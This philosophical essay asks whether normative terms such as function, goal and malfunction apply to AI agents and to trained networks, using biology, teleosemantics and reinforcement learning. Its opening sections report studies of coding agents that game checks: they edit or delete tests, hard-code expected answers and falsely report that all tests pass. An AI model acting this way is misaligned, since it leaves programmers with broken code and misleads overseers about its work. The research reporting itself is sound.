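# Attributing goals and functions to AI agents without reducing normative concepts

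## What is normative about saying that an AI agent has a goal or a function?

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) often describe systems by their purposes. They say that a spam filter is for catching spam, that a chess program is trying to win, and that an AI agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) has the goal of booking a flight. Philosophers call such descriptions normative because they apply a standard that the system can meet or fail to meet. A filter that lets spam through is a bad filter, but a stone isn't defective for letting spam through, because that standard doesn't apply to it. A descriptive statement applies no standard and says only what is, was or will probably be the case, such as that the filter let through forty messages on Tuesday. Philosophers of biology have disputed for decades whether anyone can state in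 purely descriptive terms what it is for a heart to have a function or an animal to have a goal. The same question arises for AI agents, since researchers report that agents "cheat", "hack" and "pursue goals", and each of these terms implies a standard.

A small case shows how many standards can apply. A program adds sales tax to a price. For one price it returns 107 where the right answer is 108, so a test that checks for 108 fails. The programmer tells a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to make the failing test pass. The agent changes 108 to 107 in the test, runs it again and reports that all tests pass, although the program still calculates the wrong tax.

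Someone might say that this agent failed, cheated, got what it wanted, or malfunctioned, and these are four different claims. To say that it failed is to say that it didn't do the job the programmer intended, which was to correct the tax. To say that it cheated is to say that it broke a rule, which an agent can do whether or not it does the job well. To say that it got what it wanted is to attribute a goal to it and report that it achieved that goal. To say that it malfunctioned is to compare it with what it is supposed to do, and that comparison depends largely on who or what set the standard. For a camera, the manufacturer did. As the philosopher Garson observes, a camera malfunctions when it cannot do what the manufacturer made it for. A language model has a manufacturer too, but training shaped its behaviour in detail, and if training rewarded passing tests, an agent that edits the test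 may be working exactly as it was trained to.

### Five standards for one edit

At least five standards bear on the edited test.

1. The task as the person who set it intended it. The programmer wanted the right tax and did not get it.
2. The limits of what the programmer authorised. If nobody put the test file off limits, expressly or by obvious implication, the charge of cheating weakens, though the failure remains.
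3. What training selected for. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system to increase a numerical reward. Where that reward came from passing tests, edits of this kind may be among the behaviours that training strengthened.
4. The agent's own goal, if it has one. Relative to the goal of a passing test the agent succeeded; relative to the goal of a correct program it did not.
5. Morality. In a hobby project the edit hardly matters. In software that calculates drug doses, a false report that all tests pass could be part of a serious wrong, whoever turns out to be answerable for it.

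The test is a way to check whether the program meets the first standard, not a sixth standard, and it can give the wrong result.

Experiments on coding agents show that an agent can meet one of the first two standards without meeting the other. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written specification. For example, one altered test requires the answer 3 where the correct answer under the specification is 2. The instructions told agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed had taken a shortcut. GPT-5, then a leading model, passed 54% of the tasks in one set of realistic multi-file problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others obeyed the ban on editing but still violated the specification, either by returning an object built to count as equal to anything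 or by writing code that recognised the test and produced the expected answer.

How often the models took shortcuts depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. On simpler, single-function problems, GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, took shortcuts more than 85% of the time under the two loosest prompts. The strictest prompt, which told them to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, reduced the rates to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The loosest prompt made an impossible request, for a program that follows the specification and also passes every test. The rates stayed above 85% when the next prompt dropped the demand to pass every test, so it is a weak defence of the shortcuts to say that the models were obeying half of an impossible order.

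An agent that stops has not completed the task either. When *ImpossibleBench* let agents flag the problem for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the multi-file problems fell from 54% to 9%. *The Troy Moment* (2026), which also uses coding tasks that agents cannot complete within the rules, examines what makes an agent stop, escalate, reinterpret the constraint or carry on. An agent that stops or escalates fails the first standard but respects the second, so a score that counts only finished tasks ranks it below an agent that cheats.

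The opposite combination also occurs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in a folder where they could edit any file, including the test script. In one run, Google's Gemini edited the test script, yet its solution was correct even by the original script. *EvilGenie* still counts the edit as reward hacking, which it defines as optimising a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent. In several other runs, Gemini solved the problem and then deleted the test files. The paper classes this as misaligned behaviour that falls short of reward hacking, and suggests that training had probably taught the model to clean up its own test files. If that explanation is right, the deletion meets the third standard but violates the second, and the first is met throughout.

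Even the first standard is sometimes unclear. Nine of the *EvilGenie* problems had tests that rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's coding agent wrote the expected answers straight into its code on four of those nine, but on only one of the 145 sound problems. These numbers are small, but when the stated problem and the tests conflict, it is hard to say which the agent was supposed to satisfy. The human reviewers also found some of these cases hard to classify.

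Researchers have begun to keep the standards separate in their methods. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) labels individual sentences from an agent that must not modify its unit tests. A sentence counts as citing the integrity principles only if the agent uses them as a reason or constraint. A remark about what the task's specification requires does not count, even if it contains the word "spec".

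The third standard explains an oddity in the phrase "reward hacking". *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that such behaviour often reflects an agent optimising its objective exactly as specified, in a way its designers did not intend. The same act is therefore a success by the scoring rule and a hack by the designers' standard. The fourth standard is the hardest to apply from outside. According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found that frontier models hacked the reward in over 30% of runs on research-engineering tasks and showed awareness that users did not intend this. This awareness is evidence that the models did not simply misunderstand, but it does not settle which goal, if any, they had instead.

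### "Supposed to" without a moral ought

The function of the spike protein on the virus that causes COVID-19 is to get the virus into cells. A copy too misshapen to do this is defective because it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, even though nobody morally ought to want it to work. So when we say what something is supposed to do, we apply a standard to it without recommending that anyone help it meet that standard.

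This is all that most philosophers mean when they call functions normative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a man's pineal gland, which has the function of secreting melatonin even if it is damaged and cannot. The gland can malfunction, but we can't conclude anything about what anyone ought to do without a further premise, such as that the man's health matters. Defenders of teleological theories therefore call functional norms "descriptive", but the label can mislead because it is used for two claims. One is that a function statement gives no instructions, as the virus example shows. The other is the disputed reductive thesis that descriptive facts alone fix what the standard is.

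A standard can also apply to something that is not guided by it. *Norms of Intentionality* defends such norms for mental states, arguing that they help make a thought the thought it is but do not work by motivating the thinker to obey them. Likewise, the programmer's intention makes the edited test a failure whether or not the agent understood that intention.

Moral and functional evaluations of an AI agent can differ in either direction. An agent built to write fraudulent emails works well when people fall for them. An agent that refuses to write one has failed at the task its user intended, but it may have acted rightly.

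### Functions, goals and rationality

A function is what a part or a system is supposed to do, even when it fails to do it. Rubner (2022) points out in *Normal-proper functions in the philosophy of mind* that saying the function of a corkscrew is to remove corks also specifies what corkscrews are supposed to do. Most theories of biological function try to distinguish function from malfunction, and functions from lucky uses, such as noses holding up glasses. Tugby's *Teleology* makes both distinctions a test of any adequate theory. The philosopher Robert Cummins rejects this demand, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996). He holds that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the larger system, so a heart that cannot circulate enough blood because of a hole in its wall simply lacks the function of doing so. Whether "function"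 is a normative word therefore depends partly on whether design, history or present workings determine a thing's function.

A goal is an outcome that sets the standard for whether a whole system's behaviour counts as succeeding or failing. A heart has a function but no goal. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) gives the example of a stag's antlers. It makes sense to ask what the antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Parts and traits have functions, while the whole animal has goals, such as finding food or a mate. Processes are an intermediate case. The biologist Ernst Mayr counted blood circulation as goal-directed and the heart as its "executive organ".

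Function and goal can differ even for a single behaviour. Freshwater plankton move up and down each day, and experiments with artificial light suggest that the movement's goal is to keep the light around them constant. The philosopher Larry Wright thought its function was to provide a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks escape from predators is more likely. On either account, the plankton track light but benefit from something else. Similarly, a coding agent that its developers trained to produce correct programs might track whether its programs pass tests, in a setting where programs that pass are usually correct.

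Instrumental rationality, which means choosing means that suit one's goals given one's information, is a further standard that we can apply only after settling on a goal. Changing 108 to 107 was quick, easy and rational if the agent's gowas to pass the test, but useless if its goal was to write a correct program. Attributing goals also depends on some degree of instrumental rationality. Okasha argues that we can treat a person as an agent only if they have enough unity of purpose, meaning that their goals roughly cohere and their actions tend to further them. With too little unity, we can no longer say what the person is trying to achieve.

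### Three senses of "goal-directed"

Biologists attribute goals in three contexts, which Okasha separates because the word does different work in each.

The oldest of these debates, from the mid-twentieth century, was about processes that reach an endpoint despite disturbances. For example, the body keeps the water content of the blood at about 90%, in different ways and after different disturbances. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, thought this flexibility and persistence distinguished goal-directed processes from others. But his account has difficulty excluding a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever one drops it.

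Researchers who study animal behaviour use a stricter definition, in which goal-directed behaviour must come from a mental representation of the goal. One experiment is to train a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting from habit. A similar experiment for the coding agent would be to tell it that the tests no longer count and see whether it still edits them.

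Evolutionary biologists use "want" in yet another way when they say that female rats kill malformed young because they do not want to waste resources on them. This is a claim about why natural selection favoured the behaviour, and it implies nothing about what goes on in the rat.

Okasha doubts that the first usage refers to a single natural kind. He thinks that some animals probably have goals in the second sense. He defends the third usage as a useful fiction based on a real fact, which is that most organisms show unity of purpose.

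People use all three senses when they talk about AI, often without saying which one they mean. "The agent wants the tests to pass" can mean that it gets them to pass by whatever means are available, that an internal representation of passing tests drives what it does, or that training selected for passing tests. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal, is unusually explicit in choosing the first. It calls agents goal-oriented in that they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs, and it uses "want" in a "purely behaviorist sense". Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, similarly divide research on measuring goals into behavioural approaches, which look at what a system does, and mechanistic ones, which look for goals in a model's internal states. Evidence for a goal in the behavioural sense is not automatically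 evidence for one in the mechanistic sense.

### What "reduction" can mean

Someone who asks for a reduction of "function" or "goal" may want a definition that a competent speaker could put in place of the word. The standard objection to defining a thing's function as "what natural selection favoured it for" is that William Harvey correctly said what the heart is for in the seventeenth century. He knew nothing of natural selection, so he cannot have meant that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on biology reports two replies. Ruth Millikan holds that "function" is a theoretical term of modern evolutionary biology and that the analysis of ordinary concepts has no bearing on it. Karen Neander accepts such analysis but confines it to the concepts of the relevant scientists. *Two dimensions of the biological function debate* (Chen 2024) usefully distinguishes accounts that biologists'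 usage can overturn from accounts that philosophers put forward despite that usage.

A different question is what the facts consist in. People recognised water long before they knew its chemical nature, and when they discovered that it is H₂O, they were not learning what "water" means. Reduction in the strict sense answers this kind of question. It states in purely descriptive terms what a normative claim consists in, so that nothing normative is left over. Harvey's ignorance is therefore no objection to it. Nagel's programme had a similar aim. As Tugby describes it, scientists may go on speaking of functions and goals, but in principle they could say everything in terms of mechanism.

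Engineers usually want something else, a measurable substitute. *SpecBench* (2026) gives a coding agent a visible set of tests, one for each feature, and keeps back a second set that uses the features in combination. Its "reward hacking gap" is the visible score minus the hidden one:

Δ = s_val − s_test

An agent that scores 100% on the first set and 70% on the second has a gap of 30 points. This gap is easy to compute and useful, but an honest programmer who is poor at making features work together could have the same one. *EvilGenie* reports errors in both directions for a related method. Some legitimate solutions failed a hidden test because they missed an unusual case, and some solutions that exploited weak tests passed every test. The hidden tests could not reveal Gemini's edit to the test script, because the program was correct. To recognise any of these as errors, Gabor and colleagues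 had to use their own judgement of what counts as a real solution, which is the standard the measure was meant to stand in for.

Goal-directedness also has a substitute, in a definition that Rajcic and Søgaard discuss and criticise. Under this definition, a system's decisions are goal-directed towards some quantity to the extent that they can be predicted well by assuming that they optimise that quantity. A good substitute may track what people care about closely enough for most purposes, but that would not make it a definition of the word or an account of what goal-directedness consists in.

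One can also decline to reduce the norm, in three ways. Non-reductive realists treat the norm, or the directedness towards an end that underlies it, as a real and basic feature of the world; Tugby defends a view of this kind about natural powers. Interpretivists locate the norm in people's practice of interpreting a system, as Daniel Dennett does with his intentional stance, the policy of predicting something by treating it as a rational agent. Quietists use normative words without offering a theory of them. A programmer who says that the agent cheated, restores the 108 and corrects the tax understands "cheated" well enough to act on it.

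## Can a system's function be defined by its design, its training or its present workings?

A programmer can say that editing a test is cheating without having a theory of functions. Philosophers have tried in four main ways to define what a thing is "supposed to" do in purely descriptive terms. They have defined its function by the intentions of the people who make or use it, by the effects for which natural selection or learning kept it, by what it now contributes to a larger system, or by what it does to maintain the system it belongs to. These proposals were first developed for things like hearts and hammers. A trained neural network is a harder case because people set up its training but nobody designed its parts.

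An invented example can test these answers. A firm trains a network to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays. Training gradually adjusts the network's weights, the many numbers its behaviour depends on, to reduce its errors on a collection of sample X-rays. Most of the samples that show pneumonia come from one hospital, where technicians leave a small metal marker in the corner of the picture. During training, one unit of the network (a component that combines several numbers into one) comes to be active whenever the marker is present, which reduces the errors. The firm then sells the network to another hospital, which uses no markers. There the unit stays inactive and the network misses a patient's pneumonia. It isn't obvious whether the unit malfunctioned, the whole network did, or neither did.

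### Why error is the test

People say that an organ isn't working properly or that an animal has made a mistake, but they don't call a planet's orbit faulty. Barandiaran and Rama draw this contrast in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* and conclude that any explanation in terms of ends has to allow for error. If a thing's function were whatever it does, the function of a stopped heart would be to stay still. A definition of function therefore has to distinguish what a thing does from what it is supposed to do.

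Theories of representation have to meet the same requirement. The theory that a brain state represents whatever regularly causes it fails to do so, because it leaves no room for error. A frog snaps its tongue at flies and sometimes at other flying debris. On this theory, the state behind the snap represents flies-or-debris, so the frog is never wrong. johnswentworth, Kumar and Petersen (2024) discuss this difficulty in the Alignment Forum post *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, where Petersen's example is Santa Claus, whom people can think about although he has never caused anything.

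Teleological theories of content, or teleosemantics, address the problem by appealing to what a state is supposed to track. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these theories hold that what a representation represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. The frog's state is supposed to track flies, so a snap at debris involves an error. This makes false representation possible, but "supposed to" still has to be explained. The X-ray case requires the same notion, because if the network's unit represents whatever activates it, the unit represents the marker and never misrepresents anything.

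Saul Kripke made a related point about machines in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone tries to say which operation a calculating machine performs by listing its dispositions, meaning what it would do with every possible input. The list will include what it would do when a gear slips or a wire melts. If the machine gives wrong sums above a certain size, its dispositions fit two descriptions equally well: a faulty adder, or a perfect machine for a different operation that agrees with addition up to that size. Adding "provided that it does not break down" doesn't help, because which episodes count as breakdowns depends on which operation its maker meant it to perform.

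A network might add every pair of numbers below 100 correctly, except that it returns 118 for 60 plus 59. Its weights determine that output just as they determine all the others. Kripke concluded that whether a machine malfunctions depends on the program its designer had in mind, not on the physical object alone. Trained networks raise a further difficulty because no designer wrote their program.

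### What the makers and users intend

For ordinary artefacts, the designer's intentions are still the obvious source of function. On an intentional theory, a thing has the function of doing something if people made it or use it to do that, and it malfunctions when it can't.

This standard is more than a prediction. Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, gives the example of a pen. Someone who drops it may say that it ought to fall, but nobody would call it a bad pen or complain to the manufacturer if it hovered. Someone who says that it ought to write may well do both if no ink comes out. The standard and the prediction can also conflict, as when a driver sees that the headlights are dim and judges that the car ought to start but expects that it won't.

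Vaesen argues against philosophers such as Jonathan Dancy, who think norms concern only what people have reason to do. On Dancy's view, "a knife ought to be sharp" is normative only if it favours some action, such as an engineer's making sharp knives. Vaesen replies that an old car that no longer starts is malfunctioning even though its designer did everything a designer could, so calling it a malfunctioning car is hard to translate into a complaint about a person. He admits that such cases may not be decisive, and he defends talk of artefact norms mainly because it makes sense of engineering practice.

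The intentional theory gives the expected answer for the X-ray network as a whole. The firm sold it to detect pneumonia, and it failed to do so. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* extends the theory to language models, on the grounds that their designers intend them to produce true sentences relevant to a query. Designers can intend this even though much of the models' training consists of predicting the next word of a text.

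Functions are harder to attribute to a system's parts. An engineer who has never heard of the marker unit can't intend it to do anything, and the philosopher Hurshman (2024) concluded that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes a solution. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to that deployment function, whether or not anyone knows about it. The account is modelled on the case of Roman concrete, which resists seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that don't fracture easily. The Romans knew nothing of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, and on this account that is enough to give the minerals a function.

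According to the paper, a component malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic" contribution, but that word needs explaining for a network. Samples of Roman concrete can be compared with one another, but there is only one marker unit. Its characteristic contribution could be the one it used to make, but then its function would depend on its history, which the theory was meant to avoid. It could also be the contribution the unit makes on most pictures, but that is a matter of frequency and changes from one hospital to the next.

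The usual counterexamples to intentional theories are things intended for a purpose they can't serve. If someone makes an amulet to ward off plague and the wearer falls ill, it sounds odd to say that the amulet malfunctioned, since it never could have worked. The same might be true of a network that a firm sells for reading criminal character from faces. Intention alone doesn't distinguish a broken instrument from one based on a false theory.

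### The effects that selection or learning kept

Hearts have no designer, so theories of biological function usually appeal to history. The simplest is Larry Wright's 1973 formula: the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Pumping blood counts as the heart's function because it is a consequence of the heart's being there and also explains why the heart is there.

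Christopher Boorse objected to Wright's formula with an example. A scientist runs a rubber hose from a supply of chlorine to a laser. The hose breaks, and he breathes in the gas and collapses before he can mend it. The break releases gas, and it persists because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it. Wright's formula therefore implies that releasing chlorine is the function of the break. But nobody would call a smaller break defective because it let the scientist finish his repair. Similarly, a bug in a training script might happen to crash the monitoring program that would have reported it, and so persist because of the crash.

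Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid giving the leak a function by requiring a history of selection. In Neander's version, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured traits of that type. The break in the hose does not descend from earlier breaks that were selected for releasing gas. The requirement also allows for malfunction. A malformed heart has the function of pumping, even if it has never pumped, because it belongs to a line of hearts that natural selection preserved for pumping.

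Biological evolution is too slow to give a network's parts their functions, so defenders of historical accounts of function have broadened the kinds of history that count. Justin Garson includes selection without reproduction, as when a brain keeps some connections between neurons and loses others. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), includes learning from feedback, in which the consequences of a behaviour lead a system to repeat it. Shea's extension suits neural networks better, because the usual training method repeatedly adjusts the weights of a single network in whatever direction reduces its errors, rather than selecting among rival units.

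Goldstein and Levinstein apply the idea to language models in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), treating the trained weights as encoding the functions that training selected. It is disputed how far such functions extend beyond text. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Coelho Mollo and Millière are inclined to think that a model trained only to predict text has no functions directed at the world, though it may gain some from examples in a prompt.

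On this theory, the marker unit works perfectly in the second hospital even though the network fails its users there. Training kept the unit because it responded to the marker and so improved the score. (In his account of learning from reward, Patrick Butlin tries to settle which of these two effects is the function.) If a memory fault changed one weight so that the unit was active for every picture, the unit would malfunction, because it would no longer do what training kept it for. The distinction between a broken network and a badly trained one is useful to engineers, who can fix the first by reloading the weights but have to retrain the second.

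Defining function by a history of selection can still attribute functions to the wrong things. In fruit flies, a stretch of DNA called a segregation distorter damages the sperm that carry the other copy of the chromosome, so it ends up in 95–99% of a male's working sperm. It survives because it disrupts sperm production, but biologists don't call that its function. If training strengthened an AI agent's tendency to exploit faulty tests, the case would be similar, since the tendency would persist because of an effect that defeats the purpose of the training.

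### What a part does now

Robert Cummins defines a part's function relative to some capacity of the larger system, without reference to history. The part has the function of doing something if it can do it and if its doing so helps explain how the system has that capacity. The marker unit in the X-ray network, for example, has the function of raising the output when a marker is present, relative to the network's capacity to sort pictures into two groups.

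Much research on the internal workings of networks seems to consist of analyses of this kind, which researchers can test by switching a part off and watching what changes. But these analyses alone can't identify malfunctions. Like Cummins's damaged heart, the damaged marker unit would simply have lost its old function and begun to play another role. This is why *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* ties components to how people use the whole system.

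Boorse's remedy was a statistical standard, by which a part malfunctions when it contributes less to survival and reproduction than is typical for parts of its type. Critics reply that if an epidemic blinded nearly everyone, blind eyes would be typical but still unhealthy. A similar case is easy to imagine with networks, because a faulty update can reach every copy within hours. The fault would then be typical, so no copy would be defective by Boorse's standard.

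The standard objection to Cummins is that his account allows too many functions. A mutated gene contributes to a tumour's capacity to grow, so relative to that capacity its function is to make the tumour grow. Similarly, the marker unit has the function of producing misses relative to the X-ray network's capacity to miss pneumonia in the second hospital. That description could help an engineer find the fault, but it doesn't mean that the unit is supposed to make the network miss pneumonia.

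### What keeps the system going

*Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) describes a long-standing contrast between artefacts, which get their purpose from outside, and organisms, which appear to have theirs in themselves. The organisational account tries to explain this appearance without appealing to evolution or anyone's intentions. A living body must keep rebuilding itself from food and energy, and each part depends on the others to do so. Barandiaran and Rama hold that the heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body presuppose pumping for their maintenance.

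Malfunction can then be defined by the present organisation. The other organs need blood at a rate that varies with the body's activity, and a heart that beats too slowly to meet that need is malfunctioning, whatever its ancestors did. The usual counterexample is reproduction. A Pacific salmon dies after spawning, so its reproductive organs do nothing to keep it alive, yet they plainly have a function. Defenders can reply that the self-maintaining system is the line of salmon rather than the individual fish, though this brings back some of the history they wanted to avoid. The account may also be too broad, since a candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it. Barandiaran and Rama distinguish such simple cases from organisms, which also produce their own parts.

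They class cars and tables with rocks, as things that don't maintain themselves, and an ordinary trained network seems to belong with them. Its weights are a file. People and machines outside the network keep the file safe and the server running, and the marker unit's activity contributes to neither. Even if correct diagnoses keep the hospital paying and the payments keep the server on, the firm is what maintains itself, just as it is when a good toaster brings in money for its manufacturer.

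A network that keeps learning from its own actions comes closer to having functions in this sense. Barandiaran and Rama extend their account from bodies to habits, which grow stronger with use. They think that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, and that norms of behaviour appear only when many habits depend on one another, so that each can help or harm the whole. A network in training does produce some of the experience that strengthens its behaviour. To attribute functions to its parts, an engineer would also have to show that its behaviours sustain one another. Once training ends and the weights stop changing, the network's actions no longer strengthen its behaviour.

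### Two identical networks, one of them an accident

Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact duplicate of him, Swampman. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, presents the challenge this poses to historical theories. Swampman has no history of selection, but he is now just like Davidson, and representation seems to depend on how a creature is now. Papineau accepts cultural selection and selection among neurons as sources of function, but notes that this is "still a historical requirement", so the difficulty remains. Historical theories imply that such a creature's states have no content, which *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) treats as arguably a bad result.

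An AI version of this case replaces the man with a file. Suppose that a random-number generator happens to produce exactly the weights of the X-ray network. The two networks give the same answer for every picture and miss the same patient. On the selected-effects theory, the trained network's units have functions and the accidental network's units don't, so the same damage to the marker unit is a malfunction in the trained network but only a change in the accidental one. On Cummins's account, the two networks are alike, and neither can malfunction. On the organisational account, they are alike because neither has any functions of its own. On the intentional theory, the accidental network acquires a function as soon as a hospital begins to use it, and if we also accept deployment functions, its units acquire theirs at the same time.

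In the Alignment Forum dialogue, Ramana Kumar thinks that the historical answer misses the point. Evolution explains how something as unlikely as a heart came to exist, but Kumar wants to know what about the heart itself makes pumping its function. A swamp heart, which has no evolutionary history, pumps too. Similarly, people made hammers for driving nails, but he thinks something about that arrangement of matter also makes it good for driving nails. He would say that a hammer had the function of a doorstop all along.

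Petersen agrees that denying functions to swamp hearts is unattractive, but he disagrees about the hammer. He calls its function derived, meaning that the hammer has it because of what people intend. A living thing has original functions, by which he means that the system itself benefits when its parts perform them. He also doubts that a purely causal answer to Kumar's question is possible, and he thinks replacing causes with information might not help either. If the notion of information already includes a standard of correctness, it can support an account of function but can't get rid of the standard. If it doesn't include one, it may be too weak to support the account.

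The third speaker, John, sides with Kumar and gives the example of jigsaw pieces, which even an alien might see as made to fit together. Petersen replies by imagining pieces of driftwood he has gathered from around the world because they happen to form a perfect sphere. They fit together, he says, but he has no sense that they were supposed to before someone had a use for them. John answers that the purpose belongs to the pile, not to the separate pieces, and proposes a test based on how briefly one can describe the pile as the result of optimisation.

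Abram Demski, in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, doubts that safety research needs to settle the case. He distinguishes things that some process actually optimised from things whose structure looks optimised, whatever produced them. Requiring the actual history for meaning implies that Swampman's thoughts aren't about anything, while requiring only the structure implies that "1+1=2" means something even when drifting gas particles form it by accident. Demski regards this as a choice more than a dilemma, and says he could mostly live with the historical option because the example needs a miracle. He adds that Swampman's brain would soon start correcting its own thoughts, which would give them a history. The accidental X-ray network wouldn't acquire one this way, since its weights no longer change.

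Demski is right about the odds of a random match, which are one in 2<sup>16,000,000</sup> for a network with a million 16-bit weights. But safety researchers could face a similar problem in practice, because engineers sometimes make a new network by averaging the weights of two trained ones, and no training run has adjusted the result. If a unit in the merged network behaves strangely, a selected-effects theorist has to decide whether it inherits a function from two parent units that may have done different jobs.

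A comment under Demski's post distinguishes two ideas that the word "original" tends to combine. A function is original if nobody's intentions brought it about, and intrinsic if it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. If the selected-effects theory is correct, the marker unit's function could be intrinsic without being original. The firm's intentions led to the training, but the effect for which training kept the unit doesn't depend on how anyone now describes it.

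### Where each proposal assumes a standard

The intentional theory gives the whole network a clear standard and fits the way people talk about products. But an intention that a network detect pneumonia is itself something the world can fail to satisfy. The theory therefore explains a standard for machines by a standard in human minds, which it leaves unexplained. Anyone who then explains human intentions by teleosemantics has to rely on selection in the end. Demski does this when he traces a language model's purposes through its training to its makers, and from them to evolution.

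The selected-effects account comes closest to a reduction. It distinguishes functions from accidents, and breakage from bad training, without reference to anyone's wishes. Late in the dialogue, Petersen wonders whether this captures what he was after, since saying that a heart results from an optimising process is different from saying that it is supposed to pump. A defender can answer that there is no further fact to capture, because being supposed to pump is having a history of selection for pumping, just as water is H₂O. According to Demski, Papineau has defended teleosemantics with this comparison. If the identity holds, it is a reduction in the strict sense.

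The comparison with water is weaker at one point, because philosophers adjusted their account of the history that confers functions until it agreed with verdicts they already held, whereas chemists didn't choose the formula for water to suit their opinions about which liquids deserved the name. Philosophers first required ancestors, to exclude the gas leak, and then allowed feedback, to include learning. The identity may still be true, but their judgement that a leak isn't supposed to poison anyone came before the theory and helped to shape it.

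Cummins's analyses only describe how a network does what it does, and a standard appears only when someone chooses which capacity matters. A diagnostic network's weights explain its correct diagnoses and its missed ones equally well, but the hospital has a reason to prefer the correct ones. In the organisational account, the preferred outcome is that the system continues. Dependence alone doesn't make that outcome a standard, because a storm depends on warm water just as the liver depends on the heart, yet nobody says that the sea has malfunctioned when the storm dies out.

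Kumar is more open about where the standard comes from in his last suggestion in the dialogue. He proposes that things that work for something we care about are supposed to keep working. On this view, the swamp heart has a function. The accidental X-ray network is also as faulty as the trained one when it misses a case of pneumonia, because the patient needs a diagnosis just as much in either case.

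## When does training give a system a goal as well as functions?

On the selected-effects theory, training gave the X-ray network's marker unit a function. Few people would say that the network as a whole was trying to find pneumonia, though people readily say that a program trained on video games is trying to win. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this difference is real and comes from how the two systems learned. On his account, training can give functions to a system's parts without giving the whole system a goal, which requires a particular kind of training.

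### Dretske's bird and the panda classifier

Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that behaviour is action when thought governs it. Dretske set three conditions for an output to count as an action:

1. An internal state of the system correlates with some feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with the feature.

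A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three. Its visual system goes into a certain state when red pellets are in view, and because the pellets taste good, learning connects that state to pecking. In Dretske's view, the state then represents red pellets, and the bird pecks because it believes they are there. A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with cold and switches on the heating, but its manufacturer made the connection, so it isn't an agent. Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should count here when evolution and design don't. Butlin accepts the requirement but admits that it needs more defence than he gives it.

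Butlin's own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It learned from labelled examples, as the X-ray network did. After training, some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda", and training preserved that causal link because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but Butlin says it pursues no goal and only performs a function, as a heart does.

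A follower of Dretske could accept that AlexNet is a very minimal agent. The oddness of that description isn't enough to support the objection, so Butlin looks for a difference in the training that would.

### How credit reaches an action that earns nothing

In AlexNet's supervised training, every picture came with the right answer, and the network's answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward after each action and observes the new situation, which its action helped to produce. It isn't told what the best action would have been, and an action that brings no immediate reward may be the only way to reach a later one.

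Q-learning, the method behind a system that learned to play Atari games at a human level in 2015, deals with this by keeping an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it adjusts the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

R is the reward just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the current estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity in square brackets is the temporal difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a new one based on R and Q(s′, a′).

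Suppose a player picks up a key, which earns nothing, and then opens a chest, which earns 10 points and ends the game. α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the estimates for both moves start at zero. In the first game, picking up the key leaves its estimate at zero, because the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. Opening the chest produces an error of 10, so its estimate rises by half of that, to 5. In the second game, picking up the key leads to a situation with an estimated value of 5, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 and the key's estimate rises to 2.25.

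| After game | Estimate for taking the key | Estimate for opening the chest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |

With more games, the estimates approach 9 and 10. Now suppose the player could instead take 2 points immediately and end the game. The estimate for that action also starts at zero and can never rise above 2. So after the second game, a system that chooses the action with the highest estimate will take the key, even though taking the key has never itself earned a point.

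### From functions to goals

Butlin builds this sensitivity to consequences into what he calls the instrumental view. On this view, an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. First, at least some of its responses to particular inputs come from a process that involves learning. Second, that process is sensitive to instrumental value, which means that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and that it "functions to promote a specific form of feedback" over episodes of interaction.

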